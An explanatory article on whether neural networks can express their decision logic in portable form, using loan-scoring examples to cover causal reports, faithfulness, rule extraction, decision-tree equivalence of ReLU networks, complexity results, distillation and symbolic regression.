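# Whether neural networks can write out their decision logic in a form other systems can use

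## What it means to write out a decision procedure

An artificial neural network is a computer program that learns from examples how to turn an input into an output, such as a photograph into the name of an object, a loan application into a credit score, or the start of a sentence into its next word. Nobody writes the steps. A training process adjusts a large set of numbers until the outputs fit the examples well enough, and only those numbers remain when training ends. It is an open question how fully they can be translated into a written procedure that a person could follow, an ordinary program could run, or a different network could use.

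The question hardly arose for earlier AI systems. Expert systems ran on rules that people had written, and many explained a conclusion by putting those rules into words, for which *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019) prefers the term "knowledge verbalization". *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) repeats a typical example: a tax cut is appropriate because its preconditions are high inflation and trade deficits, and current conditions include both. Such explanations proved inadequate for users, but they did state the rules the system used, whereas a trained network has no such rules to print.

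### A small network that scores loans

For example, a lender might use a neural network with three inputs: the applicant's annual income and existing debt, both in units of £10,000, and years at the current address. The first of two intermediate units computes income minus twice the debt, and the second computes three minus the years at the address. Each then replaces a negative result with zero. The network's output is the first unit's value, minus half the second's, minus 2. The lender approves the loan if the output is zero or higher.

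This description reads like a procedure only because a person has already put the network into words. The file that holds the trained network contains no more than this:

1, −2, 0, 0, 0, 0, −1, 3, 1, −0.5, −2

These eleven numbers, which stay the same for every applicant, are the network's *weights*. (Specialists call the added constants, such as the 3, *biases*.) *Activations* are the intermediate numbers that the network computes for one input. An applicant who earns £30,000, owes £5,000 and moved house a year ago produces activations of 2 and 2 and an output of −1, so the lender refuses her.

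Leaving out the constants, a network of this shape is one function inside another, y = g(W_hy f(W_xh x)), where x is the input, W_xh and W_hy are the two tables of weights, and f and g are fixed operations such as replacing negatives with zero. *Towards a Universal Continuous Knowledge Base* (2020) treats this whole function as the network's knowledge. In practice, the function is much harder to read than the lender's. Training rarely produces round numbers or exact zeros, so each intermediate unit usually mixes all the inputs. Wachter and colleagues point out that the internal state of a modern system can contain millions of interconnected variables.

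Training adjusts a network's weights without ever producing a sentence or a rule. It starts from arbitrary weights, runs the network on past applications, compares the outputs with what the borrowers went on to do, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. It repeats these steps many times. This process favours any weights that give good outputs, and many different settings give the same outputs. For example, doubling the weights leading into the lender's first unit and halving the weight leading out of it would change the file but none of the decisions. For this reason, *Active Long Term Memory Networks* (2016) calls the association between parameters and knowledge "vague".

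A language model is a much larger network, trained to predict what comes next in text, that answers questions by generating one short piece of text at a time. Many language models write out intermediate reasoning, called the *chain of thought*, before the final answer. This reasoning looks like the missing decision procedure and may sometimes be close to it, but it is also output generated by the same weights, and the activations behind each word are still not written out.

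### Three answers to one refused applicant

When the applicant asks why the lender refused her, she could be asking for the *decision procedure*, the steps that lead from any application to a decision. The invented lender takes an applicant's income, subtracts twice the debt, and counts a negative result as zero. It then subtracts £5,000 for every year short of three at the current address, and approves the application if the result is £20,000 or more. Her £30,000 income falls to £20,000 because of her debt and to £10,000 because of her recent move, so the lender refuses her.

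She may want to know only which facts about her affected this one decision. A statement that identifies those facts is a *causal report*. In the main example from Wachter and colleagues, a lender rejects an applicant whose income is £30,000 but would have accepted the applicant if it were £45,000. They distinguish such statements sharply from accounts of an algorithm's internal logic, because a counterfactual describes only how the result depends on external facts, and a lender can provide one without examining the system's internals.

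Three such counterfactuals are true of the applicant here. She would have got the loan with £10,000 more income, with two more years at her address, or with no debt. Each change is sufficient and none is necessary. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) gives this as a reason not to rely on counterfactuals, because the lender does not know which change would be easiest for the applicant.

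Which factor counts as the main one also depends on the comparison used. *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems* (2020) generated reasons for credit denials for the same model by comparing applicants first with the average and then with values predicted from similar applicants. Under the second comparison, the loan amount stopped counting against them and annual income became the primary reason.

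US law requires lenders to give refused applicants a causal report. The CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's interpretation of the rule on refusal notices, requires reasons that "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". Lenders need not explain how or why a factor counted, so "length of residence" is enough. The comment also accepts more than one way of picking the reasons. For example, a lender may pick the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below people who only just passed, or below all applicants. Suppose that people who just passed the invented lender's test earn £32,000 on average, that all applicants earn £45,000 on average, and that both groups owe £5,000 and have lived three years at their address. Our applicant falls short of the first group by £2,000 on income and £10,000 on residence, so the notice would list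 residence first. She falls short of the second group by £15,000 on income, so it would list income first. Either notice would be accurate, but she could not work out the procedure from it.

The Court of Justice of the European Union asks for somewhat more. *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court's press release on one of its judgments, concerns a customer in Austria who was refused a mobile phone contract worth €10 a month because of an automated credit score. The Court held that whoever is responsible for such a decision must describe "the procedure and principles actually applied", so that the customer can understand which personal data were used and how. Providing the algorithm alone is not enough. It may also be appropriate to tell the customer how far different data would have changed the result, which is rather close to giving a causal report.

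The third thing she might receive is a *justification*, which gives reasons why the refusal was right, whatever process produced it. The lender could write that people who already owe money and have just moved miss more payments, and that another loan might leave her worse off. Both claims may be true, but the eleven weights do not compute whether she would be worse off, and an employee who had never seen the network could have written the same letter. *Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!* (2023) describes this as the difference between good reasons and actual reasons, which may coincide. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) likewise uses "justification" only for an account of why a decision is good. Some papers use the word more broadly. In *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026), justification concerns the use of a model on everyone it might affect,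 and developers and authorities must show that the model is reliable.

An explanation is *faithful* if it names what actually caused the output. An explanation can give good reasons for an output without being faithful, and it is easy to mistake such a justification for a causal report when the writer is fluent, whether the writer is a model or a person.

### Who receives the explanation, and how to test it

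An explanation is *portable* if a recipient that does not have the original weights can use it. The applicant or a loan officer needs words and few enough steps to keep in mind. A conventional program needs instructions without gaps, and the lender's procedure converts directly:

```
score = max(0, income - 2 * debt) - 5000 * max(0, 3 - years)
approve = score >= 20000
```

Another network may be able to use either version. A language model can take the text as part of its input. The model that writes the explanation is then the *provider*, and the model that gets it is the *receiver*. An explanation that works for one recipient may be useless to another. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* even denies that being an explanation is a property of a text, since whether a text explains something depends on what the learner already knows and wants to do.

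The test of a rule or program that is supposed to reproduce a network is its *fidelity*, the share of inputs on which the two give the same output. The two lines of code above have a fidelity of 100 per cent. A cruder *surrogate*, meaning a simpler model fitted to imitate the network, might approve everyone who earns £40,000 or more. If it agreed with the network on 930 of 1,000 past applications, its fidelity would be 93 per cent, but all 70 disagreements could still involve well-paid people with heavy debts. Fidelity always depends on the set of inputs tested. *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (Goworek, Hickey and colleagues, 2026) reports an unusually high fidelity. Two language models *decompiled* a small network that plays the video game Breakout, meaning they translated it into Python code, and the code chose the same action as the network in all 49,189 game states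 tested. How well language models read weights in general is in dispute, and *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) finds that the models often fill gaps with familiar templates.

Causal reports and other prose explanations cannot be run, so researchers ask whether they help an observer predict the model's output, a property called *simulatability*. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) describes two versions. In forward simulation, the observer sees an input and an explanation and predicts the output. In counterfactual simulation, the observer sees the original input, output and explanation, and predicts the output for a changed input. An observer who knows only that "length of residence" counted against our applicant could guess that a longer stay would help, but not that three years would be enough.

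An observer's predictions need to be compared with a baseline made without the explanation, because a capable observer may predict well while ignoring it. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) takes its title from this weakness. To account for it, *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) uses a two-phase test, with human users and with language models as judges, to see whether predictions improve when the explanation is added.

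Results so far depend on the set-up. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports that models' explanations of themselves carried predictive information for every model it evaluated. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) studied odd behaviour and mistakes on open-ended prompts, and compared how five observer models performed with and without the explanation. Explanations from two Qwen models did not help the observers. After the Qwen models were trained further, their explanations helped the weak observers but hurt the strong ones, because they offered confident, specific counterfactuals that were often wrong.

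Simulatability treats the model's output as the right answer, even when the model is wrong. Someone who wants to pass on a skill has to measure the *receiver's gain in accuracy* on the task. If a second lender's model correctly predicts repayment in 70 of 100 cases without the text and in 78 with it, the gain is eight percentage points. This gain does not always track fidelity. A perfect transcript of a bad credit policy may lower the receiver's accuracy, while sound general advice about lending may raise it even if the advice has nothing to do with how the provider reached its decisions.

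A justification needs to be checked independently of the network. For example, a reviewer can check the claim that recent movers miss more payments against repayment records. A justification that passes shows that the decision is defensible, but not how the network reached it.

### Two ways of avoiding the problem

If the lender hands over the network's weights, the recipient can run the network and reproduce every decision exactly. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) notes that public release of weights also lets others reuse, modify and adapt a model. But the weights don't explain the decisions, and the applicant could read all eleven of them without learning why she was refused.

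The other way is to train a second network on the first one's outputs. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean called this *distillation* in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015), which built on earlier work by Rich Caruana and his collaborators. They argued that a network's knowledge is better seen as a mapping from inputs to outputs, which can be preserved in another form, and that people too readily identify it with the network's weights.

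Their method relies on the fact that a classifier gives a probability to every possible answer. The wrong answers carry information: a picture of a BMW is very unlikely to pass for a garbage truck, but far likelier to do so than to pass for a carrot. To bring out these small differences, they compute the probability of answer i as

q_i = exp(z_i/T) / Σ_j exp(z_j/T),

where z_i is the network's raw score for that answer and T is a setting called the temperature. Take a handwritten 2 with raw scores of 10 for "2", 4 for "3" and 1 for "7". At the usual temperature of 1 the probabilities are about 99.7, 0.25 and 0.01 per cent. At a temperature of 5 they become 68, 21 and 11, and the resemblance between this 2 and a 3 is plain to see. The second network, the student, trains to match the softened probabilities at the same temperature and afterwards runs at a temperature of 1.

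On a standard set of handwritten digits, the large network made 67 test errors and a smaller one trained in the ordinary way made 146. When the smaller network was also trained to match the large network's softened probabilities, it made 74. Hinton and colleagues then removed every 3 from the smaller network's training examples. After they corrected a single constant in the smaller network that was far too low, it recognised 98.6 per cent of the 3s in the test.

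Distillation therefore passed much of what the first network had learned to the second, including how to handle a digit missing from the second's training examples, without anyone writing it down. But the student is also a set of weights, and its decision logic is still difficult to read from them. A student distilled from the lender's network would refuse the same applicant, and she would learn no more about why. Distillation can even pass on traits that nobody can see in the training examples.

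A useful account of the procedure must be explicit, compact and accurate, and it is fairly easy to achieve any two of these. A distilled network can be compact and accurate. The rule "approve at £40,000" is explicit and compact. A printed table of every possible application and its decision would be explicit and accurate. But with incomes up to £200,000 and debts up to £100,000, both in steps of £100, and up to 40 years at an address, the table would need about 80 million rows to describe a network of eleven numbers.

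## What theory says about turning a network into rules

For many common networks, an exact translation into if-then rules always exists. The invented lender's network is one of them because its intermediate units are *ReLUs*, short for rectified linear units. Each ReLU adds a constant to a weighted sum of its inputs. If the result is positive, the unit is on and outputs it unchanged; otherwise, the unit is off and outputs zero. For any given combination of on and off units, the rest of the network is only multiplication and addition, so one rule for each combination reproduces the network exactly.

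### Two units written out as rules

Suppose a second lender looks only at income x and debt y, both in units of £10,000, and uses a network with two ReLUs:

```
h1 = max(0, x - 2*y)
h2 = max(0, y - 1)
output = h1 - 3*h2 - 2
```

The lender approves the loan if the output is zero or higher. Two units that can each be on or off give four cases.

| First unit | Second unit | Output | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
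| on | off | x − 2y − 2 | approve if x ≥ 2y + 2 |
| on | on | x − 5y + 1 | approve if x ≥ 5y − 1 |
| off | off | −2 | refuse |
| off | on | 1 − 3y, which is below −2 when y is above 1 | refuse |

The two cases that always end in refusal need no rules of their own. When the first unit is off, income is at most twice the debt, and such an applicant fails both approval conditions anyway. In pounds, the whole network comes down to this:

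```
if debt <= 10000:
    approve = income >= 2 * debt + 20000
else:
    approve = income >= 5 * debt - 10000
```

For an applicant who earns £40,000 and owes £15,000, the network's output is −2.5 and the program requires an income of £65,000, so both reject the application. The program also makes the lender's policy visible. Each extra £1,000 of debt raises the required income by £2,000 up to £10,000 of debt, and by £5,000 beyond that.

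### How the number of rules grows

The same procedure works for networks with many layers, in which each layer of units takes the previous layer's outputs as its inputs. Aytekin (2022), in *Neural Networks are Decision Trees*, sets it out in general form. Leaving out the constants, a network with two layers of ReLUs computes

output = W₂ A₂ W₁ A₁ W₀ x,

where each W is a table of weights and each A is a table that multiplies a unit's value by 1 if the unit is on and by 0 if it is off. For any fixed choice of A₁ and A₂, the product collapses into a single table that applies directly to the input x.

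This gives a *decision tree*, a series of tests in which each answer determines the next test. The tree has one level for every ReLU, and each level tests whether that unit's weighted sum is positive. In later layers, the formula for that sum depends on which earlier units are on, so the tests differ between branches. Each branch ends in a *leaf*, which holds the formula for the output.

Each additional unit can double the number of leaves. Two units give up to 4 leaves, ten give up to 1,024, and a small first layer of 64 units gives up to 2⁶⁴, or about 18 billion billion. Aytekin calls a tree of that size intractable.

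Other researchers have confirmed and extended the equivalence. *Synthesizing Programmatic Policies with Actor-Critic Algorithms and ReLU Networks* (2023) includes a theorem for networks with constants and a single output. Monke, Fresz and colleagues (2025), in *Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees*, cover convolutional networks, which are common in image recognition, and recurrent networks, which process sequences. But the tree can be both exact and finite only if the graph of each unit's function is made of straight pieces, as a ReLU's is. Aytekin extends the result to smooth units only by treating a curve as infinitely many straight pieces. This makes the tree infinitely wide, and he concedes that it may not be useful.

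Many of the leaves may be impossible to reach. Aytekin trained a network with four intermediate units to compute the square of a number x between −2.5 and 2.5. The network's tree had 16 leaves, but some branches tested whether x was below 0.32 after already finding that it was below −1.16. Removing such redundant tests left five leaves, each with a straight-line formula for one range of x. These formulas show how the network will fail. Above 1, for example, it computes 3.47x − 2.83, which gives about 32 for an input of 10, when the correct answer is 100. The ranges are also not symmetric around zero, so the network had not learned that a number and its negative have the same square.

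Even for a network with only two inputs, which separates two crescent-shaped groups of points, Aytekin's tree needed 39 parameters and the network 15, although the tree took fewer calculations per decision. Lee and Jaakkola (2019) show in *Oblique Decision Trees from Derivatives of ReLU Networks* that M units are enough to represent a tree with 2^M leaves, because the branches share weights. The network can therefore be a much shorter description than the tree.

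The individual tests are also hard to read. A test in the second lender's tree compares income with twice the debt, but in a network that processes photographs, a single test may add up thousands of pixel values with different weights. Monke and colleagues call their trees "possibly too complex to understand" and instead use them to calculate how much each input contributes to an output. They still expect size to be a problem on image tasks.

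### The smallest reason for one decision

A refused applicant does not need the whole tree and might be content with a *sufficient reason*, a set of facts about her that guarantees the refusal whatever her other details are. At the first lender, an income of £15,000 is a sufficient reason by itself, because debt and a recent move can only lower the score. The applicant whom that lender refused has no reason that short. Changing any one of her three facts could have got her the loan, so only all three together guarantee the refusal.

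In *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) studied models that take yes-or-no features and give a yes-or-no answer. They examined how hard it is to find the smallest sufficient reason for an answer. A sufficient reason is a set of the input's feature values that guarantees the same answer whatever values the other features take. The difficulty of finding the smallest one depends heavily on the type of model.

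| Model | Checking a proposed reason | Finding the smallest reason |
|---|---|---|
| Linear model, which compares one weighted sum with a threshold | polynomial time | polynomial time |
| Decision tree that tests one feature at a time | polynomial time | NP-complete |
| Multilayer ReLU network | coNP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |

An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the model's size, which usually makes it practical to run. For a linear model, a program can rank the features by how strongly each one pushes towards the decision, then fix their values one by one, starting with the strongest, until no values of the remaining features could reverse the decision.

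For a decision tree, a program can quickly check any proposed reason, but there can be too many candidates to check them all. Thirty features have about a billion subsets, and sixty have about a billion billion. NP-complete means no known method avoids this kind of search in every case, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

With a network, even the check can be slow. If a proposed reason leaves 40 features open, there are about a trillion ways to fill them in. Finding one that changes the answer is enough to refute the reason, but confirming the reason means ruling them all out, which makes the check coNP-complete. To find the smallest reason, a program may have to repeat a search of this size for each candidate. Problems in the class Σ₂ᵖ have this nested form, and computer scientists believe the hardest of them are harder than any NP-complete problem.

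The difficulty comes from how much a network can express. A ReLU with a weight of −1 and a constant of 1 turns a 1 into a 0 and a 0 into a 1, which is the logical operation NOT. A ReLU can also compute AND by adding n inputs that are each 0 or 1 and subtracting n − 1, so that it outputs 1 only if every input is 1. Barceló and colleagues show that ReLUs combined this way can reproduce any logical circuit, so questions about networks are as hard as the same questions about arbitrary circuits. Translating the network into a tree first would not help, since the tree may be exponentially larger and its tests mix several features.

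Which models are easiest to explain depends on the question. Finding the fewest features that would have to change to reverse a decision is easy for trees and linear models, and NP-complete for networks. But counting the ways of filling in the open features that lead to approval is easy only for trees, and is as hard for linear models as for networks. Barceló and colleagues stress that their analysis concerns the worst case and that they do not offer it as the definitive notion of interpretability. Software often solves particular instances of NP-complete problems quickly, so these results do not predict how long it would take to explain one decision of one trained network.

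### What a shorter explanation gives up

A shorter account that is only nearly right may be good enough. Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, analyses the trade-off between length and error using *Kolmogorov complexity*. The Kolmogorov complexity K(f) of a function f is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it. Rao treats an explanation as another function, g, that approximates the model f, and proves that if

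K(g) < K(f) − c,

where c is a constant that depends only on the machine that runs the programs, then g and f differ on at least one input. The proof takes two steps. If g matched f on every input, the shortest program for g would also compute f. K(f) could then be no larger than K(g), which contradicts the assumption.

The theorem follows almost directly from the definition, which makes it secure but also means it proves rather little. It guarantees only one disagreement, which might occur on an input that nobody will submit. It also concerns the shortest program for the model's behaviour, which may be far shorter than the list of weights. Rao notes that a simple function has an equally simple exact explanation, however many weights a network uses to compute it.

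*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) studies small networks that each read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and have to output the largest. Each network has about 8,300 weights, but the obvious explanation of what it does is a single line, max(a, b, c, d). The networks are right on 99.92 per cent of inputs on average, so the line has an average fidelity of 99.92 per cent. It disagrees with a typical network on about 13,000 of the 16.8 million possible inputs, all of them mistakes by the network. An exact program would have to reproduce those mistakes, and might be much longer as a result. Leaving them out matters little to someone who wants to know how the network generally works, but it makes the line useless for predicting when the network will fail.

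A short program can still be hard to understand. Kolmogorov complexity does not measure running time or readability, and a longer program with sensible names and steps may explain more. No general method can compute Kolmogorov complexity, so a developer cannot use the theorem to find out how short an exact account of a particular network could be.

Rao also claims that no regulatory framework can combine unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations that people can understand, and negligible error. The theorem alone does not support this, because one error in 16.8 million inputs would be negligible for most purposes. Rao's attempt to set a minimum size for the error is also unconvincing. He states a lower bound for every function whose output changes at a limited rate, but a function that always outputs 5 meets that condition, and a very short program reproduces it exactly.

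### Using an explanation to shorten a proof

Gross and colleagues found a way to measure the trade-off on real networks. Starting from different random weights, they trained 151 very small *transformers*, the type of network behind most current language models. They then used *mechanistic interpretability*, which means working out a network's algorithm from its weights.

The central operation in a transformer is *attention*, which gives each item in the input a share of influence over the output. In these networks, each increase of 1 in a number multiplies its share by about 3.4, so 40 gets about 3.4 times as much attention as 39 and over 200,000 times as much as 30. The network then copies the item with the largest share. The researchers had to write down this decision procedure themselves.

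Gross and colleagues tested how useful this understanding was by using it to prove that the networks are accurate. Each proof consists of a calculation on a network's weights, which gives a minimum accuracy, and a mathematical argument that this minimum never exceeds the network's true accuracy. The proof's length is roughly the number of arithmetic operations in the calculation. They compared 102 strategies, three of which show the pattern.

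| Proof strategy | Operations | Accuracy proved, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Run the network on every input | 2⁴⁷, about 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Use the network's structure to check fewer cases | 2²⁵, about 34 million | 95.31% |
| Use the full account of the algorithm | 2²¹, about 2 million | 70.2% |

Running the network on every input requires no understanding of how it works. The 34-million-operation proof relies on the fact that the order of the numbers hardly matters, and on a proof that inputs with at most three different numbers can represent all the others. The shortest of the three proofs also uses the finding that attention rises steadily with a number's size, so it can group all sufficiently small numbers and assume the worst case for them.

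The percentages are lower because the shorter proofs guarantee less, not because the networks perform worse. Wherever the account of the algorithm leaves something out, the proof has to assume that the missing part does as much damage as possible. Among proofs that used the same simplified picture of attention, the guarantee tended to be stronger for networks that fitted the picture more closely. A guarantee can therefore be used to test whether a written procedure is faithful, though the correlation was only moderate.

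The main obstacle was accounting for how small errors combine. When Gross and colleagues simplified several tables of weights separately, each error was small, but the worst-case total was orders of magnitude larger than the actual total, which made the guarantee too loose to be useful. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't build up in practice. The networks they studied had only one layer and an easy task. If they are right, guarantees will be much harder to prove for larger networks with many layers.

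### Trained networks may be simpler than the worst case

The exponential tree is likewise a worst case, and Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, measured how far trained networks fall short of it. They counted *activation regions*, meaning groups of inputs for which the same units are on. Each region corresponds to one leaf that some input can reach. For a single layer of m ReLUs with n inputs and typical weights, the number of regions is

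C(m, 0) + C(m, 1) + … + C(m, n),

where C(m, i) is the number of ways to choose i units out of m. The second lender's two units and two inputs give 1 + 2 + 1 = 4, which matches the table of cases above. When there are many more units than inputs, the sum is close to mⁿ/n!, far below 2^m. Hanin and Rolnick proved that the average number of regions in deeper networks with random weights obeys a similar limit, provided the weights are reasonably well behaved.

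Hanin and Rolnick's experiments suggest that training does not change the number of regions much. One network had 96 units in three layers and two inputs, so its tree could in principle have had 2⁹⁶ leaves, a number with 29 digits. The formula predicts about 4,608 regions before training. When they trained the network to memorise random labels for random points, a task on which more regions should help, the count grew only by a small factor.

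The limit is much weaker for networks with many inputs. When the inputs outnumber the units, as in a small network that takes images as input, the theorem allows the full 2^m regions again. For handwritten digits, Hanin and Rolnick counted regions only along lines and flat slices through the space of possible images, where the numbers stayed low. A lender could also keep only the leaves that real applications reach, and 1,000 past applications reach at most 1,000 leaves. But the resulting rules would not cover an applicant who landed on any other leaf.

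Even 4,608 rules are too many for a person to read, but the number of regions can make a network look more complicated than it is. The five formulas in Aytekin's tree for the squaring network all approximate x², so anyone who recognises this can replace them with a single expression that is nearly right over the training range. None of these theorems shows whether a particular trained network has such a short description, or how to find one.

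## Fitting readable rules to a network's outputs

The oldest practical way to look for a short description of a network is to run it on many inputs and fit a readable surrogate to the outputs, without using the weights. *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules* (Andrews, Diederich and Tickle, 1995) classifies rule-extraction methods by how much of the network they examine. *Decompositional* methods work out rules for individual units and combine them, much as the second lender's two ReLUs became a short program. *Pedagogical* methods only query the network. *Eclectic* methods use some information from inside the network to help fit rules to its outputs.

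According to *Understanding the data*, an online overview that draws on the survey, extraction methods also differ in the type and quality of the rules they produce, including the rules' accuracy and fidelity. Copying a network's mistakes makes a surrogate more faithful to the network but less accurate.

### Growing a tree from a network's answers

*Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (Craven and Shavlik, 1996) describes TREPAN, a pedagogical method that grows a decision tree. TREPAN first replaces the label on every training example with the network's output. If a lender's network approves an applicant who defaulted, the tree is trained to approve that applicant too, because it is meant to copy the network rather than predict repayment.

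Each test in a tree splits the examples into smaller groups, so an ordinary tree-learning program has only a handful of examples to use when choosing its lowest tests. TREPAN can generate more, because the network gives an output for any input. Suppose one branch covers only applicants who earn under £30,000 and owe over £10,000. TREPAN generates more applicants who meet both conditions, draws their other details at random according to how common each value is in the training data, and runs the network on them. In the experiments, it used at least 1,000 real or generated examples to choose each test. But it draws each detail separately, so part of the tree may describe the network's outputs for combinations of values that hardly ever occur.

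To decide which branch to extend next, TREPAN gives each branch n the score

f(n) = reach(n) × (1 − fidelity(n)),

where reach(n) is the estimated share of all inputs that arrive at the branch and fidelity(n) is the tree's estimated fidelity on those inputs. A branch that receives 40 per cent of applicants and agrees with the network on 90 per cent of them scores 0.04. A branch that receives 10 per cent and agrees on half of them scores 0.05, so TREPAN extends it first.

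TREPAN's tests are *m-of-n* expressions, which are true if at least m out of n conditions hold. For example, a test might check whether at least two of these are true: income below £30,000, debt above £10,000, and less than three years at the current address. A tree that checks one condition at a time needs five tests to express this. TREPAN starts with the single condition that best separates the network's approvals from its refusals, then tries adding conditions, with or without raising m, to improve the separation.

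TREPAN stops extending a branch when it can be said with 95 per cent confidence that at least 95 per cent of the cases there get the same output. Craven and Shavlik also limited each tree to 15 tests. They compared the results with those of C4.5, a standard program that grows trees from the data without a network.

| Task | Network's accuracy | C4.5's accuracy | TREPAN's accuracy | TREPAN's fidelity | Tests in C4.5's tree | Tests in TREPAN's tree |
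|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.8% | 94.1% | 17.5 | 11.8 |
| Promoters (DNA sequences that start genes) | 90.6% | 84.4% | 87.6% | 85.7% | 11.2 | 9.2 |
| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 90.3% | 91.4% | 92.4% | 155.0 | 10.0 |
| Votes in the US Congress | 92.2% | 89.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% | 20.1 | 11.2 |

TREPAN's trees were more accurate than C4.5's on every task, although the difference on promoters was not statistically significant. Their fidelity to the networks was less impressive. The promoter tree classified DNA fairly well but was an unreliable guide to the network, disagreeing with it on about one sequence in seven. Going by the accuracy figures, the tree was right in about 40 per cent of those disagreements.

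Craven and Shavlik judged the trees' readability only by their size, and m-of-n tests make trees look smaller than they are because one test can contain several conditions. TREPAN's promoter tree had about 24 conditions in total, and C4.5's had 11.

### Copying a game player

A network that makes a series of decisions is harder to copy, because each decision affects which inputs come next. A tree trained on recordings of a network playing a video game learns only about positions the network reaches, and one small mistake can take the tree to a position the recordings don't cover. A method called DAGGER lets the tree play, labels the positions it reaches with the network's choices, adds them to the training data, and grows a new tree. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) introduced VIPER, which builds on DAGGER.

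VIPER concentrates on positions where a mistake is expensive. In Pong, it hardly matters where the paddle moves while the ball is travelling away from it, but a wrong move just before the ball arrives loses the point. For each position s, VIPER computes

cost(s) = V(s) − min_a Q(s, a),

where V(s) is the future reward expected if the network keeps playing, and Q(s, a) is the future reward expected if the player takes action a first and the network then carries on. The more the worst action would cost, the more often the position appears in the tree's training data.

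A VIPER tree with 769 nodes, counting tests and leaves, matched the network's perfect score at Pong, while a DAGGER tree needed 7,967. Three nodes were enough for cart-pole, where the player pushes a cart to keep a pole upright. But the tree for a simulated running robot had 9,757 nodes and still earned slightly less reward than the network. *Iterative Bounding MDPs* (2021) points out that extracted trees perform poorly when a tree doesn't approximate the network well. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) argues that VIPER's trees do not have the best possible trade-off between size and performance.

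These scores do not measure fidelity, since two players can each win every point with different moves. The tree also leaves out how the Pong network finds the ball, because the network takes the pixels on the screen as input, while the tree is given seven numbers, such as the ball's position and speed.

Bastani and colleagues mainly wanted a player they could prove safe. For a simplified version of Pong, they extracted a 31-node decision tree from a neural network. The tree played perfectly in trials, but a program that checks logical formulas found a starting position from which it could lose. Near the edge of the screen, the paddle moves back and forth and may miss the ball. They added a test to the tree and proved that the repaired tree never loses. The original network did not have this flaw, but they could not tell whether it had others. The proof covers only the tree, so the guarantee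 holds only if the tree plays instead of the network.

### Formulas for the parts of a network

A relationship like the law of gravity is much shorter as a formula than as a decision tree. *Symbolic regression* searches for formulas automatically. A program combines variables, constants and operations at random, keeps the short combinations that fit the data well, and varies those again. The search grows exponentially with the number of variables, so it soon becomes impractical for a whole network. *Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases* (Cranmer, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2020) avoids this problem by fitting formulas to parts of a network separately.

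They used a *graph network*, whose structure mirrors a set of interacting objects. One part takes two particles at a time and outputs a list of numbers called a message. The network adds up the messages for each particle, and another part uses the total to predict the particle's acceleration. Newtonian mechanics has the same structure, because the forces from the other particles add up and the total divided by the particle's mass gives its acceleration. If the network learns to use messages as forces, a short formula can replace the part that produces them.

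Treating the parts separately also makes the search far smaller. Cranmer and colleagues give an example with two unknown functions and a billion candidate formulas for each. Searching for both together would involve a billion billion combinations, but searching for each separately would involve only two billion formulas.

However, messages don't automatically resemble forces. For particles joined by springs in two dimensions, the true forces explained only about 3 per cent of the variation in the main message components when the network could use 100 numbers per message, but practically all of it when the researchers penalised the network for using large messages. The penalty failed for electrically charged particles, where the true forces explained 0.4 per cent of the variation, but limiting each message to two numbers raised this to 95 per cent.

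For the springs, symbolic regression found the formula

message ≈ 0.60Δx + 1.36Δy − (0.60Δx + 1.37Δy)/r − 0.0025,

where Δx and Δy are the horizontal and vertical distances between two particles and r is the direct distance. This is almost the same as (0.60Δx + 1.36Δy)(r − 1)/r, which is proportional to the force of a spring with a natural length of 1, measured along one direction. The simulation used exactly this kind of spring. Other attempts failed, especially when the network had not learned compact messages.

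Cranmer and colleagues then tried a problem with no known exact formula. They trained a graph network to predict how dense the matter around a clump of dark matter is, using the clump's neighbours. The extracted formula had an average error of 0.088, compared with 0.121 for a hand-designed formula. They also repeated the procedure without the densest fifth of the clumps. On the clumps used for training, the network's error was 0.063 and the formula's was 0.081. On the excluded clumps, the network's error rose to 0.142 and the formula's only to 0.089.

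This is one result on one problem, and the researchers fitted the formula's final constants to the data rather than to the network's outputs. To be more accurate than the network on dense clumps, the formula has to differ from it there, so it describes the network less well even though it describes dark matter better. The method also needs a part of the network with a small, well-defined job. An ordinary layered network has no obvious part like this, so researchers using symbolic regression as a step in decompilation have to find one first.

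### Rudin's objection and the replies

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Cynthia Rudin rejects the use of surrogates to explain such decisions. A surrogate misdescribes the network wherever their outputs differ, and if they never differed, the network would be unnecessary because the surrogate could replace it. A surrogate with 90 per cent fidelity is wrong about one in ten of the network's decisions, and an applicant cannot tell whether hers is one of them.

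Rudin would have the lender train an interpretable model from the start. She argues that this often sacrifices little or no accuracy when the data consist of meaningful features, as loan applications do. Her main example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. It uses more than 130 factors, but she reports that three rules about age and past crimes are just as accurate.

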